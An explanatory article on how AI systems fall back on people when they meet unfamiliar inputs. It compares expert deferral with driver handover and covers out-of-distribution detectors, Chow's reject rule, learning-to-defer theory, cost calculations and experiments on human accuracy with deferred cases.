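# When an AI system meets an unfamiliar input: asking an expert or handing control back to the operator

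## The two policies and the conditions that separate them

AI systems learn from examples, and in use they eventually meet inputs unlike any of those examples, which researchers call out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. A system's *fallback* is what it does when it judges that it should not handle a case in the normal way. Two common fallbacks involve a person. In *expert deferral*, the system passes one case to someone more competent, and the process waits for that person's decision. In a *handover*, the system returns control of an ongoing task to its operator.

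Suppose a hospital buys a new type of CT scanner, and the first scan it sends to a model that marks possible tumours is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model withholds its reading and puts the scan in the queue of a radiologist, who reads it that afternoon.

Now suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the person in the driver's seat answers messages. Unmapped roadworks have moved the lanes across the central reservation. The car sounds an alarm, and the driver has a few seconds to look up, work out where the lanes go and steer. The two systems did much the same thing up to the alarm, and what happens next depends far more on the setting than on the software.

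### Unfamiliar inputs and difficult ones

An input is unfamiliar when it differs so much from the training data that nobody can assume the system will be as accurate as usual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a covariate shift, the input's appearance changes but the right answer is still one the model can give, as when a tumour is scanned on another manufacturer's scanner. In a semantic shift, the right answer is missing from the model's list, so a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" must call an aeroplane one or the other. The model may well read the scan from the new scanner correctly, but nobody knows this in advance.

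An input can be difficult without being unfamiliar. Suppose a scan from the old machine shows a faint shadow of a kind that proves to be a tumour half the time. The training data held thousands of these, and a model that answers "50 per cent" is right. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true odds exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the odds, and it shrinks as training data accumulates. An expert may have nothing to offer on the faint shadow except a further test, but one who has read scans from the new machine for years has knowledge that the model lacks.

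*Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty measures, points out that researchers define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways, and that using it to find unfamiliar inputs misses what makes them unfamiliar.

### How a detector works and how it errs

A detector gives each input a score and triggers the fallback when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and the detector flags the input if the highest probability is low. This takes little extra computation and is hard to beat at catching ordinary mistakes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced method that consistently outperformed it across medical datasets. But confidence measures how strongly the model favours one label over the others, so it can be high even when none of the labels is right. Li and colleagues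 tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let 95 per cent of familiar images through, and on average over 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images got through as well. Low confidence may also mean only that a familiar input is ambiguous, as *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes for the systems that label what a car's cameras pick up.

Another approach measures distance from the training data. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called its features, and the detector computes how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. This fails when the network never learned the features that would distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A dog received a higher distance score than a familiar image only about 54 per cent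 of the time, barely better than chance.

Some gaps in detection are stranger. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. On photographs of skin lesions, a widely used distance score was 31.5 per cent better at detecting red ink marks, which resemble the lesions in colour, than black ones. Their explanation is that the score gives less weight to directions in which the training images already vary a lot, and colour changes tend to fall along those directions.

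The remaining approach compares several models trained for the same task. Suppose two models must choose between "tumour" and "no tumour". If each says 50 per cent, their average is 50 per cent. If one says 99 and the other says 1, the average is again 50. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is one bit for that average in both cases, and it splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models

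When both models give a probability of 50 per cent, the whole bit of uncertainty lies within the models and disagreement is zero, as expected for the faint shadow. When they give 99 and 1 per cent, each model's own uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and the other 0.92 are disagreement, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. A disagreement score of this type separated familiar from unfamiliar prostate scans without error in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*. Li and colleagues object that such scores are not guaranteed to work, because the models converge and stop disagreeing as training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

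Every detector makes two kinds of error. A false alarm sends a person a case that the system would have handled correctly. A *silent failure* is a case that the system cannot handle and does not detect, so no fallback begins. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so the right setting depends on how much harm each does. A better detector reduces both, as does a model that fails less often, which is why *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) treats robustness and detection as parts of the same task. A poor detector can be worse than none. In tests for robotic eye surgery, *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* found that, with several detectors, discarding the flagged scans left larger errors than discarding nothing.

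How much these errors matter depends on how often an unfamiliar input leads to a wrong answer, which varies widely. In one experiment in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, researchers trained models only on slides from their own centre. The models had an AUC (a ranking score where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 1.0 on other slides from that centre, but only 0.63 to 0.69 on slides from elsewhere. A disagreement threshold rejected more than half of the outside slides and at most a tenth of the centre's own, but a large share of the outside slides still went to models that performed poorly on such slides.

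Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested a model already in use for outlining the liver on 100 scans from 69 outside sites and 31 scanner models. Clinicians judged only five of the outlines to be failures, a rate close to the 3 per cent on the hospital's own scans. The confidence score caught two of the five and raised 46 false alarms. A standard disagreement score caught all five but raised 44 false alarms, and a version that compares the models' outlines of the liver's surface cut the false alarms to 22. Five failures are too few to rank the detectors precisely, but the results show that a hospital which defers every unfamiliar scan may be sending its radiologists mostly good outlines.

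Robotics has the same problem. *Robustness to out-of-distribution inputs via task-aware generative uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) addresses it with a method that raises uncertainty only when the unfamiliar part of an image is relevant to whether the robot will crash. The method improved the trade-off between how long a robot drives itself and the share of impending crashes it avoids.

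### Four responses

A system that has flagged an input as unfamiliar can carry on, defer to an expert, hand control back to the operator, or make a *safe stop*, which means bringing the task to a low-risk state without human help.

Carrying on is sensible when the likely error is small or a simpler backup method can do the job, but it can also go badly wrong. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, using a network trained on clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

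Stopping can also be dangerous, since a drone that lands the moment its vision becomes unreliable may come down in trees or on a road. Sinha and colleagues have the controller plan throughout normal operation so that it can always reach a place where the system stays safe without its cameras, such as an open field. They criticise earlier designs for assuming that some fallback, such as handing control to a human, is always safe.

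Expert deferral and handover are easy to confuse because both end with a person in charge of the decision. Deferral sends an expert a case that can wait, whereas handover gives the operator a task that is still running, along with its current speed and position and whatever the system was about to do.

### Who must respond at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels commonly used to state who is responsible for the fallback in a car.

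| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot continue | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, constantly | The driver | Immediately, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system | The driver, once the system issues a takeover request | Within a time budget of at least several seconds |
| 4 | The system | The system, by making a safe stop if necessary | No human response required |

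A *takeover request* is the signal that tells a driver to resume control, and the *time budget* is the interval between that signal and the moment the system stops controlling the vehicle. Level 2 systems have become capable enough that they are harder to distinguish from higher levels of automation. Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro can drive from one address to another through a city, but DeMattia explains in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the driver must supervise it throughout and take over whenever necessary.

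At Level 3 the driver may look away but must remain receptive. SAE International compares this to noticing a telephone ring without having monitored it. In one of its examples, a motorway system needs visible lane markings. Over a short stretch of worn paint, the system relies on its map and the car in front. When the markings disappear for longer, it issues a takeover request. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over unaided where there is an empty hard shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee this everywhere, which is the difference between it and Level 4.

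SAE International's levels describe the driver's role rather than the driver's conduct, so a person who neglects the road at a level that requires watching it still counts as the driver. Regulators have begun to address this gap. China's mandatory standard, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026). General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026).

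### Five questions about the setting

One condition is how much time the person has to respond. The radiologist has hours, or perhaps minutes if the patient may be having a stroke. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so if the driver has five seconds to take over, the car travels about 140 metres in that time.

One condition is whether the system can wait in a safe state. A scan can wait safely in a queue if the patient's condition allows the delay. The moving car has to stop to reach a safe state. Stopping may be acceptable on a hard shoulder, but in a live lane between two rows of cones it may be more dangerous than driving on.

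Another condition is whether the human is more competent than the system on this case. The hospital can choose who reads the scan, though a radiologist who is also new to the scanner is a weaker choice than the job title suggests. The car has to hand control to whoever is in the driver's seat. That is usually good enough for shifted lanes, because anyone watching the road can follow cones. It is not good enough when fog is too dense for the cameras, because the driver cannot see through it either.

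Another condition is whether the recipient already knows the situation. The radiologist does not, but this hardly matters because the images and the patient's history are in the file and will still be there in ten minutes. The driver who was answering messages does not know it either, and has to work out the traffic and the road ahead while the time budget runs out. Microsoft's design guidance on fallbacks lists the ways a hand-off to a human goes wrong, all of which a driver can meet within a few seconds: the signal comes too late or is unclear, the user does not know how to take over, or the user takes over and does not know what to do next.

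Handing control back to the operator copes better with a sudden surge of unfamiliar cases than asking an expert does. Each car has its own driver, so if a snowstorm triggers a thousand takeover requests, a thousand drivers are there to receive them. But when the hospital starts using a new scanner, every scan it produces is unfamiliar. The *deferral rate*, the share of cases that the system passes to a person, can then jump overnight while the number of radiologists stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that running Google's mammography system on live cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service revealed a distribution shift that required researchers to recalibrate the system's threshold.

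These answers depend on the details of the two cases, not on whether the field is medicine or driving. SAE International describes a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote member of staff looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another of its examples, the car meets unannounced roadworks, much like those on the motorway above, and a remote human supplies a path around them. The car does all the driving in both examples. This is expert deferral on a public road, and it is possible because the car can stop by itself, which gives the human time to look. It also has the same weakness as deferral in the hospital, because many cars share the same staff. Some medical cases are closer to the motorway one. A surgical robot with an instrument inside a patient's eye cannot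 put the operation in a queue, and if its view of the retina becomes unreliable, the surgeon at its side is in much the same position as the driver.

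## The theory of when to pass a case to a person

The standard rule for when a classifier should pass a case to a person grew out of 1950s work on character recognition and uses only two penalties and one probability. Later theory adds the accuracy of the person who receives the case. Neither version accounts for what happens while the person decides, such as a car continuing to move, so time has to be considered separately.

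### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier's best answer is right with probability p. If the system carries on, its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. If it asks a person, it pays a fixed cost and, in the simplest version, gets the right answer. Asking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

Dividing by the cost of an error and rearranging gives Chow's rule, which is to pass the case on when

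p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. The system keeps a scan if it has an 80 per cent chance of getting it right, and passes it to a person if the chance is 70 per cent. If an error is a hundred times as bad as asking, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a language-model agent that can stop and ask its user.

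Chow (1970) showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* that this rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases. If another rule passes the person a case with p = 0.9 and keeps one with p = 0.6, swapping the two lowers expected errors by 0.3 without changing the person's workload.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold p falls on, not its exact value. If asking costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8, and the system makes the same choice whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. When there are only two labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so asking is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error.

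Some errors are often worse than others, so each answer needs its own threshold for review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon. Their main scenario assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. The system should therefore ask for a review of a "cool" answer if the chance of error is above 1 per cent, but of a "warm" answer only if it is above 33 per cent. The penalties are illustrative, but most medical screening has a similar imbalance, since a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

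Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are exactly right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that the rule can be suboptimal when the probabilities contain errors. If a model is overconfident on one class and underconfident on another, a single threshold keeps too many cases of the first and too few of the second. They gave each class its own threshold, which beat Chow's rule on remote-sensing images of English farmland. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they tested on, which favours the method with more thresholds to tune.

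### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to asking, which amounts to assuming that the person is equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption. Its example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and therefore passes any suspected one to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The paper calls its alternative *learning to defer*, and proves that rejection at a fixed penalty is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every case.

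Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set the problem out with two functions. A classifier h gives an answer h(x) for the input x. A rejector r determines who decides: if r(x) = 0 the classifier's answer stands, and if r(x) = 1 the case goes to the expert, whose answer is m. If y is the right answer, the system loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

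Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and E is the average over cases. The loss is simply the share of cases that end in a wrong answer, whoever gave it. For a given input, the rejector can change only who answers, so the loss is lowest when the decision goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. The best rejector therefore defers when

P(the expert is right on x) ≥ P(the classifier's best answer is right on x)

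Both probabilities are for this expert and this case, and using averages instead can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90 per cent of scans and a model on 85 per cent. On scans with faint shadows near the ribs, the radiologist is right 60 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. Anyone comparing the averages would send those scans to the radiologist and get more wrong answers. The radiologist does better than the model on patients who have had lung surgery, if the radiologist can read the surgeon's notes and the model cannot. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by letting the expert have information that the model never receives.

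The cost of asking fits in easily. If the expert is right with probability q, asking costs the fee plus (1 − q) times the cost of an error, and the system should defer when

q − p > cost of asking ÷ cost of an error

Setting q to 1 gives Chow's rule again. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for asking, and the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, the system should defer only when its own chance of being right falls below 65 per cent, rather than the 75 per cent given by Chow's rule.

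Review by an expert who is usually right can still lower overall accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' river example, missing a warm day is so serious that the policy sends many cases for review on a slight suspicion, and the model was already right on 93 per cent of those cases. Simulated reviewers who were right 90 per cent of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 per cent without review to 91.3 per cent, while those who were right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6 per cent.

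Mozannar and Sontag learn such a policy from data by treating "defer" as one more label. The system loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, so they minimise a smooth loss instead. Training raises the score of the right label on each example, and the score of "defer" on examples where the expert was right. In use, the system picks the label with the highest score, and passes the case to the expert if that label is "defer". They proved that a sufficiently flexible model makes the same decisions as the best possible rejector if it minimises this smooth loss.

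A less flexible model can gain by specialising. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, the data contain two groups that no single straight boundary can classify well, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does poorly on each. A classifier trained with the rejector can leave the larger group to the expert and be fitted to the other.

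Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that, because of this specialisation, the classifier must decide cases it never learned to handle if the experts become unavailable. They also note that the training method requires the expert's answer on every example, whereas a fraud team, their main illustration, reviews only the purchases that are difficult for the existing system. A rule that considers each case separately will also send all of them to the best analyst, even if that analyst has time for only a few. Yu and colleagues show that when review time is limited, the system should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save and send the highest-ranked ones for review.

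### Why unfamiliar inputs undermine both rules

Both Chow's rule and learning to defer rely on probabilities that the system has estimated from familiar data. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, and the model estimates a 97 per cent chance that its reading of a scan from the new machine is right, when the true figure for such scans is 80 per cent. Under Chow's rule the system keeps the case when it should pass it on, because the estimate is wrong even though the rule is sound and the costs are correct.

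Learning to defer adds an estimate of how good the radiologist is, which has the same weakness because the system learned it from the radiologist's answers on the old machine's scans. The same network produces the "defer" score and the label scores, so an image that distorts one can distort the other. The training data doesn't show whether the radiologist does better than the model on the new scans.

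Chow's rule handles ambiguous cases well, but unfamiliar ones call for what *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) terms novelty rejection. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee good performance under arbitrary changes in the data unless it assumes something about the change or declines to answer some cases. Some methods decline a whole batch of new data at once. These guarantees cover the model's answers but not the person who receives the remaining cases.

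Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned-deferral methods with five that set a threshold on an uncertainty score. The task was to detect glaucoma in about 101,000 photographs of the retina. A good method should leave the model with easier cases, so the model's accuracy on the images it keeps should rise as it passes more cases to a person.

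Learned deferral had trouble even on familiar images. One method learned to defer mostly images showing glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, accuracy on the images this method kept was lower at every deferral rate, so it was deferring cases the classifier had right and keeping ones it had wrong. The most reliable alternative, SWAG, samples several versions of the network's weights and measures how much their answers vary. It still chose the right cases to defer despite the noise. Another uncertainty method, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did badly even on familiar images, so only some uncertainty methods have this advantage.

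They also tried photographs from a camera that was not in the training data, but none of the models classified these well enough for a test of deferral to be meaningful. A new camera is closer to the hospital's new scanner than artificial noise is, and the sensible policy for the scanner is to pass every case to a person until someone has retrained or recalibrated the model.

Yu and colleagues arrived at that policy in a different way. On the familiar stretch of the Columbia River, Chow's rule had the lowest average loss of the policies they tested, at 0.416 a day. Their own method combined six warning signals and ranked the model's errors slightly better, but its average loss was 0.567. With a threshold of 1 per cent, small mistakes in estimating low risks led to too many reviews. The method sent 44 per cent of days to an expert, compared with 31 per cent under Chow's rule.

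They then applied the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34 to 83 per cent of days. Chow's rule sent only 8 to 36 per cent of days for review, depending on the station, and never had the lowest cost. A separate detector, which measures distance from the training data, flagged every day at every station. Reviewing everything had a cost of 1 a day, the cost of one review, and this was the lowest of any policy at eight of the ten stations.

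That result assumes perfect reviewers. With these costs, if a reviewer is wrong 5 per cent of the time on a river where half the days are too warm, errors add about 2.6 a day to the review's cost of 1. The detector correctly identified the rivers as new, but it could not show which days most needed review, and the system had no other reliable way to rank them. When Yu and colleagues allowed reviews on only half the days, with reviewers who were right 95 per cent of the time, their method cost 1.773 a day and Chow's rule 1.778, compared with 1.865 for no review.

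*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a detector first sends unfamiliar cases to a person and the usual deferral policy handles the rest. The designers tune how unfamiliar a case must be before the detector sends it to a person, because the model may still outperform the person on cases only slightly outside its training data. Setting this threshold well requires some examples of unfamiliar cases with known answers, which a hospital doesn't have when it first installs a new scanner.

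### Shifting data and changing experts

Some recent methods try to make learned deferral less fragile. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a training loss for adding deferral to an existing model, and reports that it performed robustly across several datasets and types of image corruption. This suggests that the failures Wundram and Baumgartner found are not inherent in learned deferral, although artificial corruption is a milder test than a new camera. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues) instead presents two methods that switch between deferral policies according to the model's epistemic uncertainty. Both outperformed existing methods in fraud detection. Switching can work only if the uncertainty estimate rises when the data change, so it has the same weaknesses as the detectors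 described earlier.

An expert's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. An estimate of the expert's accuracy that doesn't account for the time of day will be too low in the early morning and too high in the late morning.

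Mou and colleagues' method gives the rejector a memory of whether the expert's recent answers were right, so it can send fewer cases to someone who is tiring. It raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with ordinary learning to defer, in tests on a standard set of small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could not be distinguished from chance.

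On chest X-rays, the method raised the average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836. The expert was a simulated radiologist who tires over the working week. Mou and colleagues exaggerated this tiring to make differences between methods visible, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. In the photograph experiment, removing all feedback on the expert's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check.

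*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into its method. The system decides cases one at a time while the available experts change, and it learns only whether the answer it used was right. It picks an action at random with a probability that falls from 10 per cent at the thousandth case to 1 per cent at the millionth.

They prove a limit on the system's regret, which is the gap between its total cost and the cost of the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. Under technical conditions that include simple linear scoring, expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. The limit on regret per case therefore falls to a tenth when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. In a test on 100,000 Reuters news articles with three simulated experts, the system kept sending articles to experts who were accurate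 on them, even as the experts' specialities and availability changed.

A long-run average is a weak safeguard against unfamiliar inputs, because the system can get the first hundred scans from a new machine wrong without changing the average much. The random choices are also a problem in medicine, because they include the labels themselves, so the system would sometimes give a patient a random diagnosis to learn from the result. A hospital could restrict the random choices to extra referrals, but the proof does not cover that version. Mou and colleagues' method has a different gap, since it assumes that only the expert changes and that the cases keep coming from the same source.

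### Adding time

None of these rules accounts for an important possibility, that the person fails to respond or responds without having had time to understand the case. Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000 and the system is right on 80 per cent of unfamiliar cases of this kind. Carrying on then leads to an average loss of 200.

For a scan, the hospital can ask an expert who charges 10 and is right 92 per cent of the time, but the delay costs the patient 5. It could instead ask an untrained operator, who costs 2 and is right 70 per cent of the time.

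For a car, a safe stop costs 150, which covers the risk of a rear-end collision and the disruption to traffic. A takeover request costs 2. With 10 seconds' notice, 97 per cent of drivers respond and 93 per cent of those who respond cope with the situation. With 4 seconds' notice, the figures fall to 80 and 85 per cent. The expected cost of a handover is

cost of the request
+ P(driver responds) × P(driver fails to cope) × cost of an error
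+ P(driver does not respond) × cost of what happens then

| Case | Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Carry on | 0.20 × 1,000 | 200 |
| Scan | Ask the expert | 10 + 5 + 0.08 × 1,000 | 95 |
| Scan | Ask the untrained operator | 2 + 0.30 × 1,000 | 302 |
| Car | Safe stop | 150 | 150 |
| Car | Handover, 10 seconds, then a safe stop if nobody responds | 2 + 0.97 × 0.07 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 150 | 74.4 |
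| Car | Handover, 4 seconds, then a safe stop if nobody responds | 2 + 0.80 × 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 150 | 152 |
| Car | Handover, 4 seconds, then a crash if nobody responds | 2 + 0.80 × 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 1,000 | 322 |

For the scan, the person's accuracy matters far more than the fee. The operator is cheaper to ask than the expert, but asking the operator is better than carrying on only if the operator is right more than 80.2 per cent of the time. The expert remains the better choice unless waiting costs more than 110, which it might if the patient is having a stroke or a shortage of experts makes the queue long.

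For the car, shortening the notice from 10 seconds to 4 doubles the cost of a handover, from 74.4 to 152. About a third of the increase comes from drivers who never respond, and the rest comes from drivers who take the wheel and then make a mistake. A safe stop held in reserve cannot help the second group, because the system has already given up control. Experiments have measured how long drivers take, and those measurements determine which of these rows applies to a particular car.

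The backup for an unanswered request matters most when notice is short. Without the safe stop, the four-second handover has an expected loss of 322, which is worse than letting the unreliable system continue. With 10 seconds' notice and a crash whenever nobody responds, the expected loss is 99.9, still lower than that of stopping straight away. Few designers would accept a crash after 3 per cent of requests, but in this calculation longer notice partly makes up for a missing backup.

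The loss from stopping depends on the road. With 10 seconds' notice, a handover is better than an immediate stop whenever the loss from stopping is more than about 72. On an empty hard shoulder the loss might be lower, and then the car should pull over. At the motorway roadworks, the loss from stopping might be 400. A four-second handover with that stop as the fallback has a loss of 202, so carrying on, with a loss of 200, is slightly better than the handover and much better than an immediate stop.

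Sinha and colleagues' controller keeps a safe stop possible by starting its normal plan and its fallback plan with the same command. The designer chooses how much error in the cameras' estimates the controller will tolerate. Tolerating more error makes normal operation more cautious but triggers the fallback less often.

Finally, the ranking depends on the system's estimate of its own reliability. At its true reliability of 80 per cent, carrying on costs 200 and asking the expert costs 95, so asking is clearly right. But if the system believes it is 95 per cent reliable on this scan, it puts the cost of carrying on at only 50 and doesn't ask. Nothing else in the example has changed, so the overconfidence alone has caused a silent failure.

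### When unfamiliar cases are rare

A car can give its driver more notice by sending the takeover request earlier, but it then has to act on weaker evidence, which increases false alarms. The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare unfamiliar cases are.

If 100 of 100,000 scans are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar scans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones will send the expert 95 unfamiliar scans and 4,995 familiar ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of those 5,090 scans are unfamiliar, even though the detector is excellent and far better than the confidence thresholds that Li and colleagues tested.

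In the worked example, sending an unfamiliar scan to the expert cuts the cost from 200 to 95, a saving of 105. If the expert and the system are equally accurate on familiar scans, each false alarm wastes 15 in fees and delay. The hospital therefore breaks even at seven false alarms for every unfamiliar scan the detector catches. This detector produces more than fifty, so the hospital saves about 10,000 on unfamiliar scans but wastes about 75,000 on false alarms.

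The detector breaks even only if it flags no more than about 0.7 per cent of familiar scans. Yu and colleagues' detector flagged between 1.2 and 16.6 per cent of days on the familiar river, depending on its setting. If an error costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, each catch saves 1,185, and the same rate of false alarms is worth accepting.

False alarms do a different kind of harm in a car, because each one takes control from a system that was driving well and gives it to someone who was not watching. Suppose that, with 10 seconds' notice, one responding driver in a hundred mishandles even an easy stretch of road. A false alarm then causes a loss of about 16. The request accounts for 2, and the rest comes from dangers the alarm itself created, with 9.7 for drivers' errors and 4.5 for the stops that follow when nobody responds.

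When unfamiliar cases become common, most of the detector's alarms are correct. If the new scanner produces half of the hospital's scans, 500 of the next 1,000 are unfamiliar. The same detector, at the same threshold, flags 475 of them along with 25 familiar ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms are now correct. But it also sends half of all scans to the radiologists, ten times the share it sent before.

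## Experiments on people given the cases a model declined

Learning-to-defer methods usually estimate human accuracy from past decisions that people made on ordinary cases, without a model involved. A radiologist who receives only the scans a model declined sees a harder set and may know why each one was referred. Several experiments have tested whether people in that position do as well as their past decisions predict, and whether the message that comes with a case makes a difference.

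### Wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A model scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal and defers to a person when the score falls in a middle band. The researchers set the band so that the model deferred about 1 per cent of photographs. They estimated that this would cut the human work on a month's photographs from 302 hours to about 3.

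The scheme looked good on past data. Individual volunteers had matched the consensus label on about 96 per cent of photographs, and the model had matched it on about 97 per cent. Choosing perfectly between the two for each photograph would have reached 99.4 per cent.

The researchers then recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge 80 photographs that the model had deferred. Each person saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction (animal or no animal), or both. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred all 80.

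Participants were right on 58.4 per cent of photographs with no message and 61.9 per cent with only the note. Across conditions, the note raised average accuracy from 57.4 to 60.4 per cent, and the prediction lowered it from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent. Those averages imply accuracy of about 59 per cent with both messages and between 56 and 57 per cent with only the prediction.

These figures are all far below the volunteers' 96 per cent. The gap overstates the effect of deferral, because the participants had practised on only ten photographs and the researchers had chosen the 80 so that the model was right on exactly half. Even so, a designer who used the overall record to predict accuracy on deferred photographs would have greatly overestimated it.

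Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not report how long people looked, which would have helped to test this. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 196 participants in which delegation by a model improved performance whether or not people knew about it. The results may differ because the note in the wildlife experiment marked only half of the photographs, so people could save their effort for those. In a queue that contains only deferred cases, the same note would not help people decide which cases need more effort.

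### Errors that people and models share

When participants could not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3 per cent of the photographs the model had classified correctly but only 50.5 per cent of those it had classified incorrectly, about the same as guessing between the two possible answers. Animals that are distant, camouflaged or half out of the frame are hard for both people and models to identify.

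Showing people only the model's prediction cut their accuracy on the photographs the model got wrong to 41.9 per cent, 8.7 points below their accuracy with no message. It raised their accuracy on the photographs the model got right by 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues explain that the gain was smaller than the loss because people already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so a correct prediction changed few answers. People also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure.

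Shared errors weaken the case for deferral. If the model is right on a share p of the photographs it defers, these participants would be right on

66.3 × p + 50.5 × (1 − p) per cent

of them, which beats the model only when p is below about 60 per cent. Before the researchers balanced the set, the model was right on 57.7 per cent of the photographs it deferred. Participants would have scored 59.6 per cent on those, a gain of about two points. Had they been as good on the model's errors as on its successes, the gain would have been 8.6 points.

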